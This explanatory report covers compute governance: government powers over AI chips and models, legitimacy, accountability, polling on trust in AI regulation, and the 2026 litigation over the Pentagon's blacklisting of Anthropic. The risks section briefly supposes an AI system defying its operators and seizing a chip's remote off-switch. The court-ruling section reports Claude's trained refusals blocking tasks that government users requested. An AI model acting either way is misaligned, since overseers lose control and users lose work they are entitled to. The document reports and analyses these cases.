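# Government power over AI and computing hardware: public trust, intermediaries and safeguards against abuse

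## Government powers over AI and computing hardware, and what makes them legitimate

Developers train and run modern AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, most of them in data centres. "Compute" means the computing power these chips supply, and "compute governance" means using control over the hardware, or knowledge of it, to regulate AI. Since 2022 governments have restricted who may buy the most advanced chips, required companies to report very large computing clusters, and arranged to test frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) before public release. Some proposals would also let a regulator switch a model off.

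Government powers over AI and computing hardware could help a state prevent a serious accident or attack, but they could also help it watch researchers, punish a critic or shelter a favoured firm. Whether people have good reason to accept these powers depends on who holds each one and who can check the holder. One recurring idea is to give part of the work to a trusted intermediary, such as a cloud company or an auditor, which would stand between the state and those it regulates and keep the records, run the checks or carry out the orders.

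### Why regulators turn to hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so regulators can control them in ways that don't work for data and algorithms.

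Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The 13 large US sites in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* accounted for about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. But estimates made from outside are rough. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between about 1.0 and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Satellite images also don't show which models a data centre is running. To learn that, a regulator needs records from inside the data centre, which raises privacy problems.

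Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. Regulators can also count chips, add up their speed, and measure the work of training a model by the number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. Such counts are less reliable than they look. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported numbers, with no independent technical check.

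Finally, the production and ownership of AI hardware are concentrated in a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. A government can therefore influence most frontier AI development through a handful of firms, and so can anyone who gains improper influence over that government or those firms.

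This reach may not last, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few compute-rich developers as long as adding compute keeps improving models. Ansari sees less time to act, estimating that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. Chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for rules based on them to work for only about that long. A government that believes time is this short has a motive to take the powers before building the safeguards.

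### Four kinds of power

The power to know is a government's power to require others to give it information. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total capacity of clusters able to perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Another order revoked it in January 2025.

The power to allocate or deny lets a government decide who gets chips or computing time. The United States has used it since October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China.

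Pre-release review lets government testers examine a model before the public can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute does this by agreement with developers, and no statute requires them to take part.

The power to stop a model applies to a system already in use. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a regulator who traces harmful output to a particular model and works with the cloud company hosting it to shut the model down.

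Mistakes in using these powers cause different kinds of harm. A model that was wrongly shut down can come back when the order lapses, but its customers may not return. A developer wrongly refused chips is delayed by months. A trade secret leaked from a government file can't be made secret again, so the power to demand information can do more harm than it first appears.

The argument for such powers is that penalties after the fact are weak. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so thieves can use it almost anywhere, as can anyone if the developer has published it. No company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A state that stays out also leaves the decisions to someone else. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes governing authority drifting to large technology companies beyond democratic reach, and summarizes the dilemma: "Ability without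 legitimacy is capable oppression; legitimacy without ability is accountable impotence."

### Legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for a belief. He considered a regime legitimate when the people under it accept its authority, out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Opinion polls measure something like this, which is more clearly called "perceived legitimacy". Most philosophers mean a quality that gives people good reason to accept a power, whatever they currently think of it. A power can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, a majority may approve of a secret monitoring programme that nobody could justify to the people it monitors, or distrust a careful one.

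*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) surveys the main accounts of where the good reason could come from. John Locke argued that it comes from consent, since no one comes under another's political power without agreeing to it, at least tacitly. David Hume objected that real states almost always began in violence. The British testing agreements rest on consent of a sort, but it came from the developers, not from the people a dangerous model might hurt.

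A second answer is fair procedure. In its purest form, this view holds that a democratic decision is legitimate because of how people reached it, even if it turns out badly. The philosopher David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is fair too. Thomas Christiano replies that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Someone applying this view to a rule on chips would ask whether a legislature passed it, whether those affected had a say, and whether the officials who apply it have to follow it themselves.

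The third is based on results. Jeremy Bentham held that a law's legitimacy depends on its contribution to citizens' happiness. Joseph Raz's subtler version is that an authority is justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. A testing agency could claim authority on that ground if it found dangerous flaws more reliably than developers do. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that arguments from total benefit convince only those who stand to gain, and other critics add that knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule.

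The procedural view is hardest to defend in emergencies. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for the remedy is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. Climate change and pandemics are the usual examples. Someone defending emergency powers over AI could use the same argument, but would have to show that all three conditions hold, and robust evidence is scarce for a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

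*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks that any proposal for a new authority specify which conception of legitimacy it relies on. For powers over AI, procedure is probably the easiest basis for outsiders to check, because a prevented catastrophe leaves little to observe and the test results that would prove a regulator prevented it may be secret.

### Accountability

A fair decision procedure does little good if nobody can question the decision afterwards. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, more loosely, an interest group.

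This narrow definition excludes many practices that are called accountability. A ministry that publishes how many chip licences it refused is transparent, but it becomes accountable when a court can ask why it refused a particular licence and annul the refusal. Consulting companies before writing a rule does not count either, because consultation involves no judgement on past conduct. Consequences need not be formal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still secure redress, because parliament or a minister may act on the findings.

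Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible. Intermediaries could make this worse. Suppose an auditor reports a fault, an official orders a shutdown based on the report, and a cloud company carries out the order. Each can blame one of the others. Dividing a power limits what any one holder can do with it, but someone must still be accountable for the result.

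The purposes of accountability sometimes conflict. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, restrains abuse by the executive, but it also lets judges override elected representatives when they use it to strike down laws.

### The risks that supporters of compute governance see

Sastry and colleagues favour compute governance but describe at length how it could go wrong. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that report. They also note that several of the report's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, and say that suspicion of bias towards AI developers is healthy.

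The first risk is to privacy. Almost every part of life involves computers, so monitoring computation can expose people's health, politics or business plans. Most of the proposals cover corporate developers, not consumers, but a cloud company's usage records could still reveal a lot about its customers.

The second risk is that commercial secrets will leak. Developers increasingly hide how much compute went into a flagship model, sometimes from most of their own staff. Each official who receives the figure adds another way for it to reach a competitor or a rival state. A leak could also speed the spread of the capabilities that the rules aim to contain.

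Economic harm is harder to estimate. Much of the growth in digital technology came from people who could try things without asking permission. Know-your-customer checks, which require a company to identify its customers before serving them, might start with a few giants and end up covering much of the industry. In early 2024, renting enough compute for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the US order, cost at least $100 million. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two to two and a half years, so the cost of reaching a fixed threshold halves in the same time, and the rule spreads to smaller companies even if no one changes it.

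The last risk is concentrated power. Companies may try to use the regulator for their own ends, and officials have more to gain from corruption. Large stores of information attract thieves. An attacker, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could gain control of a remote off-switch in a chip. Requiring several parties to all approve a large training run prevents any one of them from acting alone, but it also gives each of them a veto over technical progress.

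Against these risks Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. In 2022 AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced.
2. Collect as little as possible, and use technology that could confirm compliance to a regulator, perhaps as a single yes or no, without revealing anything else.
3. Reserve controls before the fact for harms too large to compensate afterwards.
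4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Write limits into statute, both on what regulators may demand and on how they must proceed: public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors general, judicial review, advisory boards and published reports.

The first four mostly narrow the power. Only the fifth gives anyone a way to resist an official who ignores the limits, and its items differ in strength. Under Bovens's test, a published report provides transparency, while a court that can overturn a decision is a forum that can impose consequences. The list does not rank these items or specify how quickly a court should act.

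Technical limits help most where the state only needs to verify something. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in ways to check or enforce rules, argues that an agreement limited to verification would give governments no new power to restrict anyone. A worldwide regime that controlled computing would be far easier to abuse. The paper proposes confining the system to genuine threats to international security and writing protections into national law or even constitutions. Those protections would still need a court or legislature willing to enforce them against its own government.

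### Six abuses to watch for

Surveillance is the use of computing records to track people or companies the rule was never meant to cover. Poor security can let the collected data be stolen even if every official is honest. Retaliation means denying a company chips, delaying its review or stopping its model because it criticised or sued the government. Favouritism means using the same discretion to help a company, such as by giving a well-connected one its licence early. A government can also favour its own country's companies. France's AI Commission complained that the 2023 US order reinforced American dominance by slowing the development of AI abroad.

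Scope creep, the spread of a power or dataset to purposes it wasn't granted for, is the abuse most likely to look reasonable at each step. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) imagine the FBI using authority over chips to tap the mechanism Apple uses to block unauthorised apps on iPhones, and logging what it finds in a national database. They recall a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's phone. Apple fought the demand, the FBI paid a private party to break into the phone before the hearing, and no court settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help.

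Capture happens when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. It can happen to a ministry that depends on the industry for expertise or to an auditor that depends on it for fees. Fear of the other five abuses can make capture more likely, because a company that dislikes inspection has good reason to talk about government overreach.

### Five questions for comparing powers

The definitions and the list of abuses lead to five questions that apply to any of these powers, whether a ministry or an intermediary holds it.

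1. Who may use the power? The answer should name an office, and where an intermediary carries out the order it should be clear which of the two answers for a mistake.
2. Under what written standard? Legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because courts can compare conduct with detailed rules. A bare reference to national security leaves a judge little to compare it with.
3. Who must be told? A company cannot contest a decision it has not heard of, or one that comes without reasons. Some secrecy is justified, for instance where an explanation would reveal a dangerous weakness in a model, and then some other body has to hear the reasons in its place.
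4. Who can reverse a decision, and how fast? A ruling that arrives after a year may vindicate a developer whose customers left in the first week. Speed matters on the other side as well, if a court suspends an order that was holding back a real danger.
5. How would misuse come to light? A developer whose model goes offline knows at once. A company whose records an official has read for the wrong purpose may never find out, so detection depends on access logs, inspectors and whistleblowers. Favouritism is harder again to see, because the company that benefits will not complain, and often only someone who can compare many decisions side by side will notice the pattern.

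## What surveys show about public trust in governments to regulate AI

Polls about AI regulation measure both whether people want governments to regulate AI and whether they trust a particular government to do it. Most Americans want more regulation, but most also doubt the government that would write and enforce it. In most other countries with comparable surveys, more people trust their government on AI than distrust it, though levels of trust vary greatly between countries.

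### Demand for regulation

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California polled 2,980 Americans. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% thought the same about data centres. On AI, this view was held by 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day.

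Other pollsters find smaller majorities. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little. Americans are more divided over what they expect federal regulation to do. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% expected it not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and most of the rest were unsure.

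Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development.

Pollsters rarely ask about a specific government power. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is an exception. It found that voters preferred mandatory pre-release review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. AIPI is an advocacy group, so this result deserves less weight than it would from a neutral pollster, but it fits the pattern of the other polls.

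### Trust in one's own government and in foreign ones

The broadest evidence on trust comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 3,605 Americans in late March. Interviewers asked how much trust people had in their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure.

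The table gives the percentage with a lot of trust or some trust, for seven of the 25 countries and for the median country.

| Surveyed in | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| UK | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
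| 25-country median | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

More people distrusted than trusted their own country to regulate AI in only five countries: Greece, Italy, Argentina, Brazil and, narrowly, the United States. Nigerians and Greeks trusted every foreign regulator on the list more than their own.

Foreign trust in the United States to regulate AI matters for chip controls because American export rules determine who abroad can buy advanced chips, and people abroad cannot vote out the officials who make those rules. A median of 48% of respondents abroad did not trust the US to regulate AI effectively, while 37% did. In France, 71% did not.

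High trust doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement about AI policy. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI and 35% had heard nothing at all, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. Many of those who did must have been expressing general confidence in the Indian state.

Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 people in 30 countries a similar question, but used the word "responsibly" where Pew used "effectively". Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% trusted their own government, with Singapore highest at 81% and the United States lowest at 31%. Pew interviewed its American sample in the same two weeks and found 44%. The 13-point gap might mean that Americans think better of their government's abilities than of its sense of responsibility, but it could also come from differences in the two surveys' samples and questionnaires.

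### Party and general political trust

In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. (The 2025 question was worded differently, so its 44% does not belong in this series.)

That small rise is the net result of large shifts in opposite directions by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that low confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Low confidence in AI companies changed less, rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats and falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

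The pattern also appears outside the United States. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust in a foreign regulator follows people's general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. Trust also varies with feelings about AI. In Greece, 51% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their own country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were more concerned.

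The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers the related question of how people feel about governments' own use of AI. People's optimism about this use was more closely associated with their own trust in public institutions than with their country's average level of trust.

Party loyalty does not fully explain people's trust, though. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

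In Pew's American surveys, most Republicans distrusted the government as a regulator of AI in 2024, and most Democrats did in 2026. Because a power created under one president passes to the next, both parties have a practical reason to want safeguards that work no matter who governs. Pew conducted these surveys before the June 2026 order that took two AI models offline, so they don't measure its effect on public opinion.

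### Governments compared with AI companies

Whether Americans distrust technology companies or the government more depends on the question. In the USC poll, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest when developing data centres, while 59% said the same of the national government. But in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although distrust of AI companies exceeded trust by 14 points.

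These results can both be right, because building data centres in the public interest and using AI responsibly are different tasks, and "big tech" is less popular than "AI companies", scoring four points worse in Morning Consult's polling. Pew's figures are harder to compare, because 67% had low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, while 59% had low confidence in companies' willingness to develop and use it responsibly. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* has the same problem. It found that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data.

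Trust also depends on which part of the government people have in mind. In a June survey about confidence in institutions generally, Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, 27% in the Supreme Court, 20% in large technology companies and 9% in Congress. Courts and legislatures are the usual checks on an executive, so having them oversee a power may reassure fewer people than a lawyer would expect.

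### Why people want a regulator they distrust

A large share of Americans must want more regulation of data centres from a government they do not trust on the subject. In the USC poll, 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59% did not trust the national government at all on the issue. Because these figures add up to 137%, at least 37% of the sample must have held both views.

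People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government may still prefer the government, because voters can replace it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that distrust of big technology companies was a key predictor of wanting regulation. A person can also want a law because they distrust officials, if the law would limit what officials may do. Others distrust the current administration but want an agency that will outlast it.

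Some people distrust the government because it does too little about AI, and more regulation would address their distrust. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.

Supporting a government power over AI is hard to defend if someone expects the government to do more damage with it than the power would prevent. Whether people expect that probably depends on the power. A hostile official could do little harm with a duty to publish safety tests, but a lot with a secret order to shut down a model.

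### Doubts about competence and doubts about motives

People may distrust a regulator because they think it can't do the job or will use its power for the wrong ends. Fox News polls have asked about ability. In 2023, 39% of voters were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew's question, which used the word "effectively", is also mostly about ability, while the USC question about society's best interest is about motives. Ipsos used the word "responsibly", which could refer to either.

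A regulator that lacks ability needs engineers, money and access to models, but giving these to a regulator with bad motives makes it more dangerous. The remedies for bad motives are narrow legal powers, written reasons, access logs and courts that can reverse decisions quickly. But every extra procedure takes up staff time, so an agency that already struggles to keep up with AI will fall further behind.

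Outside experts could help with both problems, because they know things that officials don't and a minister can't simply order them to produce a particular test result. Whether they help with motives depends on who appoints and pays them. If AI companies do, the public may fear industry capture instead of government abuse.

Even a question about motives can group together people with opposite fears. Suppose one person thinks officials will go easy on AI companies in return for jobs and donations, and another thinks they will use chip records to watch political opponents. Both would tell a pollster that they don't trust the government to act in society's best interest, but the first would want stronger inspection powers and the second would want weaker ones, or none. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask separately whether the government can enforce the rules, whether it would enforce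 them against powerful companies, and whether it would misuse them.

### Whether independent oversight would raise acceptance

When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside the government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 11% thought the president should regulate AI. However, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of the 1,002 registered voters Fox News polled in May 2026 wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for regulation, and 54% said the same of the technology industry.

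This is only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to give an intermediary part of the work. "Independent experts" is a flattering description of a body that doesn't yet have a name, budget or record. A real one would have funders and appointed members, and some of the 48% would dislike them. Those respondents may also have pictured experts advising the government rather than making binding decisions.

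Measuring how much experts' involvement would change people's minds about a power takes an experiment. A researcher could describe the same power to everyone, such as requiring cloud companies to report large customers, and tell a randomly chosen half that an independent inspector reads every request and publishes the number refused. The difference in approval between the two halves would measure the inspector's effect. Navigator Research asked everyone to choose from one list, so the preference for experts in its poll doesn't measure that effect.

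### What trust scores prove about legitimacy

None of these findings concerns chip tracking, government access to computing records or orders to switch off a model. AIPI's question about pre-release review comes closest. Majorities that favor "more regulation" or have low confidence in the government are therefore weak evidence of whether the public would support or oppose chips that report their location, which most respondents have probably never heard of.

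Trust scores measure only perceived legitimacy, so India's 89% doesn't show that its safeguards are good. Because Democrats and Republicans live under the same safeguards, when Democrats' confidence falls and Republicans' rises over the same two years, at least one group is reacting to something other than the quality of those safeguards.

Low trust can still be justified. People who have seen a government punish its critics have good reason to expect it to do so again, but pollsters count their answers the same way as those of people who simply dislike the president. Finding out whether distrust is justified requires looking at how officials have used the powers they already hold.

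Distrust also has practical effects, whether or not it is justified. A company is less likely to voluntarily report a dangerous flaw in its own model if it expects retaliation, and an engineer is less likely to hand over sensitive records if they expect a leak. A regulator that depends on such cooperation will know less, and may then ask for powers to compel it.

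## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and two conflicting court rulings

In early 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from military work and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits from its military contracts and had publicly criticised the Pentagon's demand. It sued in two courts. In August a judge found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, but in September an appeals court upheld part of the exclusion on national security grounds. Although the case concerns government purchasing rather than control of chips or models, the litigation has produced an unusually detailed record of how officials treated an AI company that refused their demand.

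### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks a target and strikes without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of enforcing them.

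In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. By then both sides were also arguing in public.

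Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

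### The announcements and the designation

The next afternoon President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

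Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Several civilian agencies had already acted on the President's post, some within hours. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

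The Pentagon relied on two laws that allow it to exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of both on 9 March, but had to do so in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
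| Whom the Pentagon must notify first | Congress | the supplier, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

### Judge Lin's judgment

Lin provisionally blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she gave final judgment, mostly for Anthropic.

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

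Much of the evidence on motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's files contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation and called his decision final. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

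Her inference is strong, but some parts of it are stronger than others. A government can depend on a product and distrust its maker, which would explain why Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it. It is harder to explain why Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" on 2 March and was close to a deal with it two days later.

He did so in a four-page memorandum that contains the government's entire risk analysis. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use. The government did not rebut this.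 Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that the only thing specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", which came from its questions and public criticism.

Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, and pointed out that talks continued after Amodei spoke out. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger in the two years they had been in place. The lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, so accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

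The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's liberty or property. Harm to reputation alone doesn't trigger this protection, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work. It received no warning of the ban and no chance to respond, and it learned the factual grounds for the designation only by suing. Lin thought a response could have changed the outcome, since the memorandum rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to its models that the company could easily have corrected. The government can act before giving notice in urgent cases, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but it showed no such urgency here.

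Lin also ruled against the Pentagon under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts annul agency decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis. She read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for its contract terms. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six letters. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

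Lin ruled for the government on some points. She rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September 2026, concerned the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

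Katsas started from how Anthropic builds Claude, which the company trains to refuse certain tasks and describes giving values and a character of its own. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had then arisen over whether Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed. Anthropic's proof that it cannot reach installed models does not remove this worry, because a model can refuse an order as a result of training that ended months earlier.

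Lin had discussed what appear to be some of the same incidents but gave them much less weight. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the announcements that the company had no objection. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none, whereas the majority needed only a reasonable basis for doubting that Claude would work as intended.

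The majority could apply a lower standard because of how it read the 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On those definitions, a supplier that builds refusals into a model is controlling its design in a way that denies the user a function. The supplier's intentions are irrelevant, because the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

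The text gives this reading some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. One argument for a narrower reading is that a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it, and this list begins with sabotage.

The judges had already deferred to the Pentagon in the spring. On 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, and they sped up the case.

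In September the majority again held that courts owe the Pentagon more deference on questions that involve assessing national security. It concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The usual reasons for this deference are that commanders know more than judges about what fails in combat, and that voters can remove a President who balances the risks badly.

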